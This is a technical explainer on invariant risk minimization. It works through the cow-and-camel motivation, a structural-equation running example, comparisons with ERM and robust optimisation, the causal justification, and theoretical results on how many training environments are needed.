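# Invariant Risk Minimization: the Objective and Its Gradient-Penalty Relaxation

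## Learning from several environments

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a predictor on data from several sources, such as different countries or cameras, so that it relies only on relations between input and label that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (July 2019). It builds on invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016). That method uses the fact that the distribution of a target given all its direct causes stays the same when an experimenter intervenes on anything but the target.

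"IRM" can refer to the exact objective or to an approximation called IRMv1. The exact objective is a constrained optimisation problem that is hard to solve, so people usually minimise IRMv1 instead, which can have a different solution. Both have had modest success in practice. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) still defends the idea of invariance but concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited.

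### Cows, camels and shuffled data

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the problem with a thought experiment about an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show desert, so the network reaches a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on clear pictures of cows on a beach.

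*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) documents the failure to recognise cows on beaches. A commercial tagging service recognised a cow in an Alpine pasture with a confidence of 0.99, but it missed a cow on a beach and returned labels such as "water" and "seashore". The paper then measures the effect using pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A network trained on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new pictures from the same sites and 41% of pictures from nine other sites, although the overall mix of species was similar.

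Suppose the cow photographs come from two countries, and 80% of them show grass in one country and 90% in the other. The usual practice is to pool the pictures, shuffle them, and set some aside for testing. With equal numbers from each country, about 85% of the cows in both the training and test sets stand on grass, so a classifier that relies on the grass will look as good in testing as it did in training. The difference between the countries is visible only if the two collections are kept separate, and it is a sign that the link between cows and grass depends on where the pictures were taken. The animal's shape, by contrast, goes with the label equally well in both countries.

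Arjovsky and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers routinely shuffle together data from different environments. The handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers working under different conditions. The compilers of MNIST, the standard benchmark made from that collection, shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. This makes the two sets more alike, but it discards the information about what is stable from one writer to the next.

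### Terms

An *environment* is one source or condition of data collection, with its own probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. The superscript e marks the environment, so that (X^e, Y^e) is an example from environment e. A predictor f turns an input into a predicted label, and a loss function ℓ scores the prediction against the true label. The *risk* of f in an environment is its expected loss there:

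R^e(f) = E[ ℓ( f(X^e), Y^e ) ]

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training, which chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss over the pooled data. When every environment supplies the same amount of data, this minimises the unweighted average of the environments' risks. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but changes between environments. "Correlation" here means any statistical dependence, linear or not.

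The predictor f can be split into a *representation* Φ, which turns the input into features, and a *classifier* w, which turns the features into a prediction, so that f = w∘Φ. In a neural network, w is typically the last layer and Φ is everything below it. Papers use the term "classifier" for w even when the task is regression. In the cow example, a good Φ would keep the outline of the animal and drop the landscape.

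The training data cover only some environments, and the predictor has to work in a larger set, E_all, which includes environments from which nobody has collected anything. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst-case risk over that larger set, with OOD standing for "out of distribution":

R^OOD(f) = the largest R^e(f) over all e in E_all

Instead of taking a maximum over environments, one could average over a probability distribution of them. Arjovsky (2021) considers this in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that expands on the 2019 paper, and finds that it is rarely clear how to write such a distribution down. Arjovsky also points out a drawback of the maximum. If one environment is noisier than the rest, it dominates the score, and two predictors that do equally well there get the same score even when one of them is worse everywhere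 else.

### The running example

Arjovsky points out a weakness in the cow illustration. A cow's shape always goes with the label "cow", while grass goes with it 80 or 90% of the time, so ERM would favour the shape if it had unlimited photographs. ERM fails in this case because data are scarce and green is easy to pick up. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that includes three of the four IRM authors, reproduced this failure in a small linear problem. The animal features were scaled down to a hundredth of the size of the background features, and a predictor trained by ERM misclassified 40 to 47% of the test examples after the backgrounds were shuffled.

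The numerical example in the 2019 paper is harsher, because there ERM goes wrong even with infinite data. It has two inputs, X1 and X2, and a number Y to predict:

```
X1 ← noise of variance s
Y  ← X1 + noise of variance s
X2 ← Y  + noise of variance 1
```

These are *structural equations*, rules for how each variable gets its value. The arrow means assignment, not equality, and Arjovsky suggests running the equations from the top, like lines of code. The noise terms are independent of one another and have mean zero. Y depends on X1 and X2 depends on Y, so X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect of it. Overwriting the last line changes only X2, while overwriting the first changes all three variables. Arjovsky and colleagues use such changes, called interventions, to specify which environments belong to E_all.

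The training data come from two environments that differ only in s, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. In each environment separately, one can fit Y by least squares on X1 alone, on X2 alone, or on both. The variances give a coefficient of s/(s + ½) when X2 is the only input. With both inputs, the coefficients are 1/(s + 1) for X1 and s/(s + 1) for X2.

| Inputs used | Coefficients, s = 10 | Coefficients, s = 20 | Risk, s = 10 | Risk, s = 20 |
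|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X2 alone | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.048, 0.952) | 0.909 | 0.952 |

(The risk equals the coefficient on X2 in the lower two rows because the noise in X2 has variance 1.)

Only the regression on X1 gives the same coefficient in both environments, and it is also the one that describes how Y is generated. But it fits the training data far worse, with a risk of 10 or 20, while the risks of the other regressions stay below 1. X2 is a nearly clean copy of Y, so minimizing training error favors using it.

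### Why ERM and worst-environment training both use X2

Take any linear predictor aX1 + bX2 and substitute the structural equations into its error, Y − aX1 − bX2. Writing N1 for the noise in Y and N2 for the noise in X2, the error comes to (1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)N1 − bN2. The three terms are independent, so their variances add, and the risk is

R(a, b) = s·[ (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² ] + b²

The environments differ only in s, and a predictor's risk is linear in s. Its average risk over the environments s = 10 and s = 20 therefore equals its risk in an environment with s = 15. ERM on the pooled data returns the best predictor for s = 15, which is (0.0625, 0.9375) and puts nearly all the weight on X2.

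The harm from relying on X2 depends on the environments in which the predictor is later used. If only s changes, the harm is limited. At s = 0.1 the pooled predictor has a risk of about 0.88, against 0.1 for X1 alone, but it has the lower risk once s exceeds roughly 0.88. The case against X2 rests on a wider E_all, in which the equation for X2 may also change. Arjovsky and colleagues allow an environment that sets X2 to 10⁶, where the pooled predictor would miss Y by more than 900,000 and the predictor Y = X1 would be unaffected. Since E_all permits equally drastic changes to X1, the rule with coefficients (1, 0) is the only linear one whose worst-case risk is finite. In a variant in the thesis, X2 is β times Y plus noise, with β = 10 and β = 20 in training, and the sign of β can flip. The regression fitted at β = 20 multiplies X2 by about 0.05, so in an environment with β = −200 it predicts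 about −10 times Y.

*Robust optimisation* minimises the risk of the worst training environment instead of the average risk. Like the goal, its objective is a maximum over environments, but in the running example it does slightly worse than ERM. The bracket in the risk formula is never negative, so the risk is always at least as large in the environment with s = 20 as in the other, and minimising the maximum amounts to fitting that environment alone. The solution is (0.048, 0.952), which puts more weight on X2 than ERM does.

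Some versions subtract a baseline from each risk so that an environment does not dominate just because it is noisy. If the baseline is the variance of Y, which is 2s here, the maximum moves to the environment with s = 10. This only shifts all the weight from the other training environment to that one, and the solution becomes (0.091, 0.909).

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, any solution of the worst-case problem is a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks. Minimising the worst risk is the same as minimising a number M subject to R^e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every training environment e, where r_e is the baseline. The regularity conditions guarantee multipliers λ_e ≥ 0, one for each constraint, such that the gradient of Σ λ_e R^e(f) is zero at the solution. These multipliers are the weights on the environments, and ERM is the case where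 they are equal.

In the running example, any weighted average of s over the two environments lies between 10 and 20, so the best coefficient on X2 lies between 0.909 and 0.952. A coefficient of zero would require an average s of zero, which is impossible with a mixture of 10 and 20. Arjovsky describes this as the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

The equivalence may not hold for neural networks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) show in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that when the losses are convex, the worst-case solution minimises some weighted average of them. This can fail for non-convex losses, because a stationary point need not be a minimum. They construct an example with two data points where the worst-case solution has a largest loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives a largest loss of 1.0. The running example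 uses the squared error of a linear predictor, which is convex, so this problem does not arise.

Their experiments also show where worst-case training works. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, so that the background usually matched the bird, and treated each combination of bird and background as a group. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. With strong regularisation, ERM classified 21.3% of the test images in its worst group correctly, and training on the worst group raised this to 84.6%. But the experimenters knew the background of every training image, so they could put waterbirds on land in their own group. In the cow example, we know only the country each image comes from, and both countries have mostly cows on grass. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the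 general point that worst-group training cannot protect a group that is missing from the data.

Arjovsky notes that no method could beat ERM on average risk in the long run if future environments were random draws from the same population as the training ones and nothing else were known about them. The running example breaks both conditions, because the test environments may lie far outside the range of the training ones, and all the environments share the same rule for generating Y from X1.

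IRM tries to exploit that structure through its only trace in the training data, a shift in the best coefficient on X2 from 0.952 to 0.976 while the best coefficient on X1 stays at 1. This small shift exists only because s differs between the environments. If both collections had come from s = 10, the best coefficient on X2 would have been 0.952 in each, and X2 would have looked as dependable as X1. Stability is also not enough by itself, because the null predictor, which outputs zero for every input, is perfectly stable but has a risk of 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore seek both low risk and a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment.

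## The objective: one classifier that is best in every environment

### The definition and the constrained problem

Arjovsky and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. A representation Φ *elicits an invariant predictor* w∘Φ across a set of environments if one classifier w is optimal on Φ in all of them at once:

w ∈ arg min over w̄ of R^e(w̄∘Φ), for every environment e in the set

Here w̄ is any classifier, meaning any function from features to predictions, and "arg min" is the set of classifiers with the lowest risk. Φ stays fixed in the comparison, so w only has to do as well as other classifiers that use the same features. In the running example, the rule Y = X1 is an invariant predictor, even though a rule that uses X2 has less than a tenth of its risk.

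The exact objective looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk over the training environments, E_tr:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ R^e(w∘Φ), summed over e in E_tr

subject to: w ∈ arg min over w̄ of R^e(w̄∘Φ), for every e in E_tr

This is a *bi-level problem*, an optimisation problem whose constraints are themselves optimisation problems. The constraints determine which predictors are allowed, and minimising the sum selects among them. Dropping the constraints would leave ERM on equal amounts of data from each environment. The sum is needed because the constraints alone give no reason to prefer a useful predictor to the null predictor.

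The objective does not determine a unique representation, because different pairs (Φ, w) can give the same predictor. For instance, doubling every feature and halving the weights of a linear classifier leaves the predictor unchanged. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) therefore distinguishes the set of pairs that satisfy the constraint from the set of predictors they produce. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues write the whole problem in terms of predictors, minimising the summed risk over all invariant f. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), which compares how much data the two approaches need, notes that its results also adapt to choosing the invariant predictor whose highest risk in any training environment is lowest.

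### The constraint as a condition on averages

For squared and logistic loss, the constraint has a simpler form. Φ elicits an invariant predictor if and only if

E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h] = E[Y^e′ | Φ(X^e′) = h]

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. In words, examples with the same features have the same average label wherever they come from.

The proof relies on w being free to take any value at each h. The risk in environment e is the expected loss among examples with Φ(X^e) = h, averaged over the values h that occur in e. So w is optimal in e exactly when w(h) minimises that expected loss at each such h. We write m_e(h) for the average label E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h].

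- For squared loss, the minimiser is m_e(h) itself.
- For logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ŷy)) with labels −1 and 1, the minimiser is log[(1 + m_e(h)) / (1 − m_e(h))], the log-odds of label 1. This increases strictly with m_e(h), so two environments have the same minimiser at h exactly when they have the same average label there.

If one w is optimal in every environment, w(h) must equal the minimiser in each environment where h occurs, so the averages agree. Conversely, if the averages agree, setting w(h) to the common minimiser makes w optimal in every environment. The equivalence fails for restricted classifiers such as a linear last layer, which cannot choose its value separately at each h.

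Some papers use a stronger condition. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, define invariance as equality across environments of the whole distribution of Y given the features. Lopez-Paz writes the constraint for cross-entropy loss and unrestricted classifiers as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), meaning that once the features are known, the environment gives no further information about the label. For a binary label, this is equivalent to requiring equal averages, because the average determines the distribution. In regression, the averages can be equal while the distributions differ. In the running example, the average of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments, but the variance around it is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction compares the distributions of the residuals, so it would reject X1, and Arjovsky and colleagues call it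 unsuited to the example for that reason.

### Feature values that occur in only one environment

The condition applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment. If a value h occurs in a single environment, there is no other average to match, and w(h) can be whatever is best in that environment.

This can leave the constraint with no effect. Suppose cameras print the date in the corner of each photograph in one country but not in the other. A representation that keeps the whole picture, including the date, never produces the same feature value in both countries. It therefore satisfies the constraint even though it includes the grass, and the objective returns the best predictor for each country separately. Kamath and colleagues describe the same danger for environments that barely overlap, where the representation can memorise the training environments.

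The overlap has to be taken between each pair of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues refer to the intersection of the supports (the sets of feature values that can occur), which with three or more environments could mean only the values common to all of them. But a value that occurs in only two of three environments still needs one w(h) that is best in both. Kamath and colleagues state the condition for pairs, as do Tang and Liu (2024) in *CRIC*, which proposes a score for how invariant a learned representation is.

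### The definition applied to the running example

The noise in the running example is Gaussian, so every feature value can occur in both environments and none is exempt under the overlap clause. Gaussian noise also makes the conditional averages linear, so the regression coefficients are enough to determine which representations are invariant.

X1 alone has the same coefficient in both environments, so it passes. The coefficients differ between environments for X2 alone and for the two inputs together, so those representations fail. A constant representation, which discards the input, also passes because Y has mean zero in both environments, so the best classifier in each always predicts zero.

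Of the two predictors that satisfy the constraint, X1 has the lower summed risk and is therefore the solution. Its total is 10 + 20 = 30, compared with 20 + 40 = 60 for the null predictor. ERM reaches a total of 1.875, a sixteenth of X1's, but its predictor violates the constraint.

A representation can also depend on X2 and still pass. The combination X2 − 2X1 is uncorrelated with Y whatever the value of s, so the best prediction from it is zero in every environment. Kamath and colleagues find the same thing in their two-bit model, which has two inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. One input agrees with the label equally often in every environment, and the other agrees with it at a rate that varies. They checked every way of grouping the four possible input pairs and found three that pass: putting all four in one group, keeping only the stable input, and keeping only the product of the two inputs.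 The product is unrelated to the label on average, so these three representations yield only two predictors, the null predictor and the one that uses the stable input.

A constant representation satisfies the constraint only if the average label is the same in every environment. If the average label differs and no other representation satisfies the constraint, the exact problem has no solution.

### Nearby requirements

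Several other methods also require something to stay the same across environments. The running example shows how much depends on what that something is.

| Requirement | X1 | X2 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average of Y given the feature (IRM) | passes | fails | passes |
| Same distribution of Y given the feature | fails | fails | fails |
| Same distribution of the feature | fails | fails | passes |
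| Same distribution of the feature given Y | fails | passes | passes |
| Equal risks | fails | passes with coefficient 1 | fails |

**Equal feature distributions.** This requirement comes from domain adaptation, which trains on labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from a target environment. Many of its methods look for features with the same distribution in both. X1 fails this requirement because its variance is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Every linear feature aX1 + bX2 also fails unless a and b are both zero, because its variance, s[(a + b)² + b²] + b², grows with s.

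Arjovsky and colleagues also give a classification example in which two environments differ only in how common the labels are. Label 1 makes up half of the source and 90% of the target. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. They conclude that accuracy in the target will be at most 20%, worse than random guessing.

The 20% figure is impossible. A classifier that is perfect on the source predicts label 1 half the time there, and therefore half the time in the target. At best, all of those predictions are correct (50% of the target) and it also labels every 0 correctly (another 10%), for an accuracy of 60%. At worst, its accuracy is 40%. More generally, if a classifier predicts label 1 with the same frequency p in both environments, its accuracy is at most 1 − |0.5 − p| in the source and 1 − |0.9 − p| in the target, so the two sum to at most 160%. The objection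 to feature matching still holds, since a classifier trained on the source alone could be perfect in both environments.

The example favours IRM only if the features identify the label without error. Suppose instead that a feature is present in 80% of examples with label 1 and 20% of those with label 0. Among examples that have the feature, 80% carry label 1 in the source and about 97% in the target, so the feature fails IRM's condition. The constant representation also fails, because the average label differs between source and target.

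**Equal feature distributions given the label.** Some domain adaptation methods match the distribution of the features across environments separately for each label. This handles the example above, where only the label frequencies change. When the label frequencies are equal across environments, this condition is stricter than IRM's, because the label and the features then have the same joint distribution everywhere, and so the same average label given the features.

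Label-by-label matching can pick the wrong feature when the distribution of inputs changes between environments. X2 is Y plus noise of variance 1 in both training environments, so its distribution given Y is the same in both. The variance of X1 given Y is s/2, which is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other. The method would therefore keep X2, the effect of Y, and discard X1, its cause. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general result for a discrete input whose label is a fixed function of the input, flipped at a fixed rate. If only the frequencies of the inputs change, the full input elicits an invariant predictor. But for almost every pair of input distributions, label-by-label matching rejects every nontrivial representation that elicits one.

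Risk extrapolation penalises differences between the risks in the training environments. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, this discourages predictors that do well in one environment only by failing in another. But Kamath and colleagues point out that an invariant predictor can have unequal risks simply because one environment is noisier. In the running example, the risk s[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b² is the same for all s only if the term in square brackets is zero, which requires a = 0 and b = 1. The only linear predictor with equal risks therefore uses X2 as its prediction of Y, and it has a risk of 1 in both environments.

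Kamath and colleagues also construct a case where requiring equal risks across environments would have helped. It has two inputs, and each alone elicits an invariant predictor. With half the squared error as the loss, one predictor has a risk of 0.47 everywhere, while the other has a risk of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, the summed risk favours the second predictor, which is worse wherever θ is positive. The sum can therefore choose the wrong predictor even when the constraint admits exactly the right ones. Requiring equal risks would have selected the first predictor.

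### Why the problem is hard to solve

Checking one candidate representation Φ is straightforward, at least when the true distributions are known, because one can find the best classifier in each environment separately and compare them. Searching over representations is harder because each change to Φ changes the best classifier in every environment. The set of invariant predictors is also not convex. In the running example, it contains both Y = X1 and the null predictor but not their midpoint, Y = 0.5·X1, since doubling that prediction lowers the risk in both environments.

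*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) removes the inner optimisation by working with the predictor f alone. It calls f invariant if no small adjustment to its outputs, made as a function of the output only, changes the risk in any environment to first order. This condition is enough for optimality because the loss is convex. For squared loss, it is equivalent to calibration in every environment, meaning E[Y^e | f(X^e) = o] = o. The condition still has to hold at every value o that the predictor can output.

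Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard. In this version there are two environments, and Φ can only keep or drop each of d input variables. The algorithm receives the exact covariances, so there is no sampling error, and it must decide whether some subset of the variables has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in both environments. Checking one subset means solving two systems of linear equations, but there are 2^d subsets. The proof translates any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying logical formulas, into an instance of this one, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. They prove a similar result, using randomised translations, for cases where the environments differ enough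 to identify the right variables, so the difficulty does not come from ambiguity about the answer.

One of their examples suggests why adding variables one at a time does not work. X1 causes Y, and X2 equals Y times a factor plus noise, where the factor is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other. In both environments, the best coefficient is 1 on X1 alone and 0.4 on X2 alone. Each variable is therefore invariant by itself, but the two together are not. The risks summed over the two environments are also equal (0.5 + 0.5 for X1 and 0.8 + 0.2 for X2), so the objective has the same value for the cause and the effect.

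The theorem is a worst-case result about variable selection. It does not show that the problem is equally hard when Φ is a neural network, although Lopez-Paz also describes the general problem as non-convex and computationally hard.

Another problem with the definition is that, with logistic loss, a best classifier may not exist. Suppose the animal's shape always reveals whether it is a cow, and Φ keeps only the shape. A classifier that gives every animal a score of 5 in the right direction has a loss of about 0.007. A score of 10 reduces the loss to about 0.00005, and larger scores reduce it further, but it never reaches zero. The arg min is therefore empty, so Φ does not satisfy the definition taken literally, even though it is the representation that IRM is meant to find.

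Kamath and colleagues fix this by weakening the requirement. For every ε > 0, there must be a single classifier that comes within ε of the lowest achievable risk in every environment. The shape then meets the requirement, because a large enough score comes within any given ε in both countries. Toyota and Fukumizu instead let the classifier output probabilities directly, so it can output a probability of exactly 1, which gives a loss of zero.

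## Causal reasons for the objective, and when invariance carries over

The exact objective enforces invariance only across the training environments, but the goal is low worst-case risk over the much larger set E_all. Arjovsky and colleagues connect the two with a causal argument that determines which environments belong to E_all and which predictor has the lowest worst-case risk over them.

### The causal argument

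Structural equations like the three in the running example form a *structural equation model*. A variable's direct causes are its *parents*, and each intervention on the equations creates an environment.

The argument assumes that all environments come from interventions on the same model, and that no variable causes itself, even indirectly. This excludes unrelated environments and systems with feedback, such as price and demand adjusting to each other. Some stable laws, such as the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, also fit the assumption badly. The gas law holds in every experiment although none of its quantities is clearly the cause of the others, which is partly why Arjovsky and colleagues treat invariance as more general than causation.

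In photographs, the causal variables are things in the scene, not pixels. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore also assumes that the process turning hidden variables into observations is the same in every environment. Otherwise nobody could recover the hidden variables in a new environment.

E_all contains only the environments that come from *valid* interventions. An intervention is valid if it creates no causal loops, leaves the average of Y given its parents unchanged, and keeps the variance of Y given its parents within a finite range. It may otherwise change the other variables in any way. Unlike invariant causal prediction, this definition lets the noise in Y grow or shrink, which does not change the best prediction.

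The condition on the average rules out any change in what the label means. If annotators in only one country label water buffalo as cows, the average label for a given animal shape differs between countries, so the shape is no longer invariant. The condition also rules out some ways of splitting a single dataset into environments. If we split the running example at s = 10 by the sign of X2, the average of Y among examples with X1 = 0 is about 2.4 in one group and −2.4 in the other, so even the true cause fails the condition. Arjovsky and colleagues warn against such splits. They also point out that splitting a dataset into random halves doesn't help, because the halves have the same distribution.

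Given these assumptions, the best predictor is the average of Y given its parents, which we can call m. It is invariant because valid interventions leave that average alone. Arjovsky and colleagues state without proof that it also has the best worst-case risk. For squared error a short argument is enough. Let V be the largest variance that Y may have given its parents, so that the risk of m never exceeds V. Any other predictor f differs from m at some input x. A valid intervention can fix every variable except Y at its value in x and raise the noise in Y to its ceiling. In that environment f always predicts f(x), and its risk is

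V + (f(x) − m(x))²

which is larger than V. The null predictor loses in the same way. It is invariant across the two training environments of the running example, but an intervention that sets X1 to 5 moves the average of Y to 5.

The proof depends on how drastic the interventions may be. If future environments differ from the training ones only in s, the proof does not apply, and the pooled predictor usually beats X1.

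### Human labels as effects of the input

Whether the argument gives a reason to prefer IRM to ERM depends on how the labels arose. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this at the end of their paper, in a dialogue between two fictional graduate students. One student reports the view of Bernhard Schölkopf, a causality researcher, that recognising handwritten digits is an *anticausal* problem, because the writer had a digit in mind and the pixels are its effect. The other replies that in most supervised learning the label is a judgement people make by looking at the image, so the image causes the label. Datasets often combine several annotators' answers, which makes the label nearly a fixed function of the image.

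If images are annotated the same way in every environment, the average label for a given image is the same everywhere. The whole image is then an invariant representation, and with unlimited data ERM's solution satisfies the constraint, so the exact objective returns the same solution. By the paper's account, the causal argument is therefore weakest for annotated photographs, including those of cows and camels. It is stronger when the label does not come from the input, as when a network predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray of the same patient.

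The students list other situations in which ERM could still fail on annotated data. The environments may not overlap, there may be too few examples, or the model may be too simple. In one of their examples, predicting Y from its cause takes weights of the order of a million, while predicting it from its effect takes tiny ones. With few examples, training needs a preference for small weights, which favours predicting from the effect. Invariance could help because the weights on the effect differ tenfold between the two training environments.

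But invariance can hurt when the model is too simple. Suppose Y = X² and X is Gaussian with mean zero. X is the only cause of Y, yet the best linear coefficient on it is zero in every environment, so the only invariant linear predictor is the zero predictor. In such cases, the students recommend reducing the invariance penalty and returning to ERM.

### The linear guarantee

Two things have to hold for training to succeed in E_all. Invariance across the training environments has to imply invariance across E_all, and an invariant predictor with a low training risk has to keep a low risk elsewhere. Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper gives conditions for the first of these when everything is linear. The data in each environment follow

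Y = γ·Z1 + ε,  X = S(Z1, Z2)

Z1 contains the causal factors, and ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of Z1. Z2 contains all other factors, which may depend on Z1 and ε in any way, and this dependence may differ between environments. A fixed matrix S maps both sets of factors to the observed input X, a vector of d numbers. Some linear map must recover Z1 from X. The setup does not require Gaussian data or a causal graph.

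The representation Φ is a d × d matrix of rank r, and the classifier w is a vector, so the predictor puts weights Φᵀw on the inputs. By the usual equations for least squares, w is optimal on Φ in an environment if

Φ E[XXᵀ] Φᵀw = Φ E[XY]

Theorem 9 states that if enough sufficiently different training environments satisfy this equation, then every environment in E_all satisfies it.

The proof is short. Let v be the weights that recover γ·Z1 from X, so that Y = v·X + ε. Substituting this for Y turns the equation into

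Φ q_e = 0, where q_e = E[XXᵀ](Φᵀw − v) − E[Xε]

Each training environment contributes one vector q_e, and all of these vectors must lie in the null space of Φ, which has dimension d − r. The environments are different enough, or in *linear general position of degree r*, if the vectors q_e would span more than d − r dimensions with any non-zero vector in place of Φᵀw − v. They would then not fit into the null space, so Φᵀw − v must be zero, and the predictor is γ·Z1.

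The number of environments comes from counting dimensions. Write the vectors q_e from m environments as the rows of a matrix. For its rank to be d − r or less, the matrix has to meet r(m − d + r) independent conditions, and the choice of Φᵀw − v offers only d degrees of freedom for meeting them. If there are more conditions than degrees of freedom, typically no choice meets them all. This happens when

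m > d − r + d/r

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, when m exceeds this number, the set of covariance matrices that violate general position has measure zero. Matrices drawn from a continuous distribution would therefore satisfy the condition with probability one.

With d = 20 and r = 10, the formula gives 20 − 10 + 2 = 12. By the theorem, 12 environments are enough, but the definition of general position requires more than 12, so the safe number is 13. At rank 1 the formula gives 39. Higher-rank representations need fewer environments and also discard less information, which Arjovsky and colleagues find encouraging.

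Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the rank of Φ has no connection to the objective, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the solution that IRM returns. The rank also cannot exceed the number of hidden factors, so for an image with 10,000 pixel values and 20 hidden factors, the formula gives at least 10,480 environments. They add that the theorem does not cover cases with fewer environments.

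The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the running example violates it. The combination X2 − 2X1 with a weight of zero satisfies the least-squares equations for every value of s, so adding more values does not rule out the resulting null predictor, which is not the causal one. IRM still finds X1 from two environments because X1 gives a lower risk than the null predictor.

### Three environments where the theorem needs thirteen

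Arjovsky and colleagues tested the linear case on an enlarged version of the running example, with ten causes of Y and ten effects (d = 20, r = 10). They used three training environments, with the size of the noise set by e = 0.2, 2 and 5. Each experiment drew 1,000 samples from them.

There were eight setups, one for each combination of three choices:

- The learner observed the causes and effects directly, or only after a random rotation had mixed them.
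- A ten-dimensional hidden variable influenced the causes, Y and the effects, or had no influence. When it did, the data violated the assumptions of Theorem 9, because the noise in Y was no longer independent of the causes.
- The environment changed the noise in Y, or the noise in the effects.

The experiments in *Invariant Risk Minimization* used IRMv1, the penalised loss, and chose its penalty weight λ by performance in the environment e = 5, so they needed no data from outside the training environments. They compared IRMv1 with ERM and invariant causal prediction, measuring the squared error of each method's estimated weights on the causes and the size of its weights on the effects, which should be zero.

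IRMv1 had the most accurate weights in all eight setups, and in most of them its weights were orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction was too conservative and rejected most of the inputs as causes. This kept the weights on the effects small but made the weights on the causes very inaccurate.

Three environments may have been enough because, as Arjovsky and colleagues suggest in calling Theorem 9 pessimistic, in many problems the average label given Φ can match across even two environments only if Φ has found the causal factors. How these environments differ also matters. In the version of the problem that Aubin and colleagues use, a single variance describes each environment, and all the covariances are linear functions of it. If Φ and w satisfy the least-squares equations at two values of that variance, they satisfy them at every value, so further environments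 add no new constraint.

Aubin and colleagues found that IRMv1 did well on this problem with three environments, five causes and five effects. Its squared errors on test data with shuffled effects were 0.20, 11.98 and 21.27 in the three environments, compared with 1.62, 14.25 and 24.22 for ERM. A predictor trained on data in which the effects were already shuffled had errors of 0.05, 11.27 and 19.93. Adding more effects did not make IRMv1 worse.

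They also tried a classification problem in which the spurious features separate the classes along a different random direction in each environment. With three environments and five spurious features, IRMv1 misclassified 48 to 49% of the test examples, about the same as random guessing. It approached the best possible result only with about six environments, one more than the number of spurious features.

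### One environment more than spurious features

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this threshold is exact for a similar model. The label y is 1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², the same in every environment. The d_e spurious features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e depend on the environment. The input is an invertible linear mixture of all the features, and each of the E training environments supplies unlimited data.

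If the number of environments E is greater than the number of spurious features d_e, then, barring coincidences among the means and variances, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If E is at most d_e and the means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features, and has strictly lower risk than the best predictor based on the invariant features alone. So the objective has the right solution if and only if E is greater than d_e. For ten spurious features this means 11 environments, compared with 13 in Theorem 9.

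The best classifier for a Gaussian feature with mean y·a and variance σ² multiplies the feature by 2a/σ². The spurious representation therefore uses a direction p along which a/σ² is the same in every training environment. Each environment imposes one linear equation on p, so a solution exists as long as there are no more environments than dimensions.

Two spurious features with variance 1 might have means (2, 0) in one environment and (0, 2) in another. The direction p = (1, 1)/√2 gives a mean of √2 in both, so the same classifier is best in both, and it is right 92% of the time using this feature alone. In a new environment with mean (−2, 0), the mean along p is −√2 and the classifier is right only 8% of the time. If that environment had been in the training data, neither p nor any other direction would have satisfied the constraint.

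Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses *only* spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. This happens when the spurious features separate the classes more clearly than the invariant ones do. In the example above, invariant features that are right 84% of the time would give more training errors than p.

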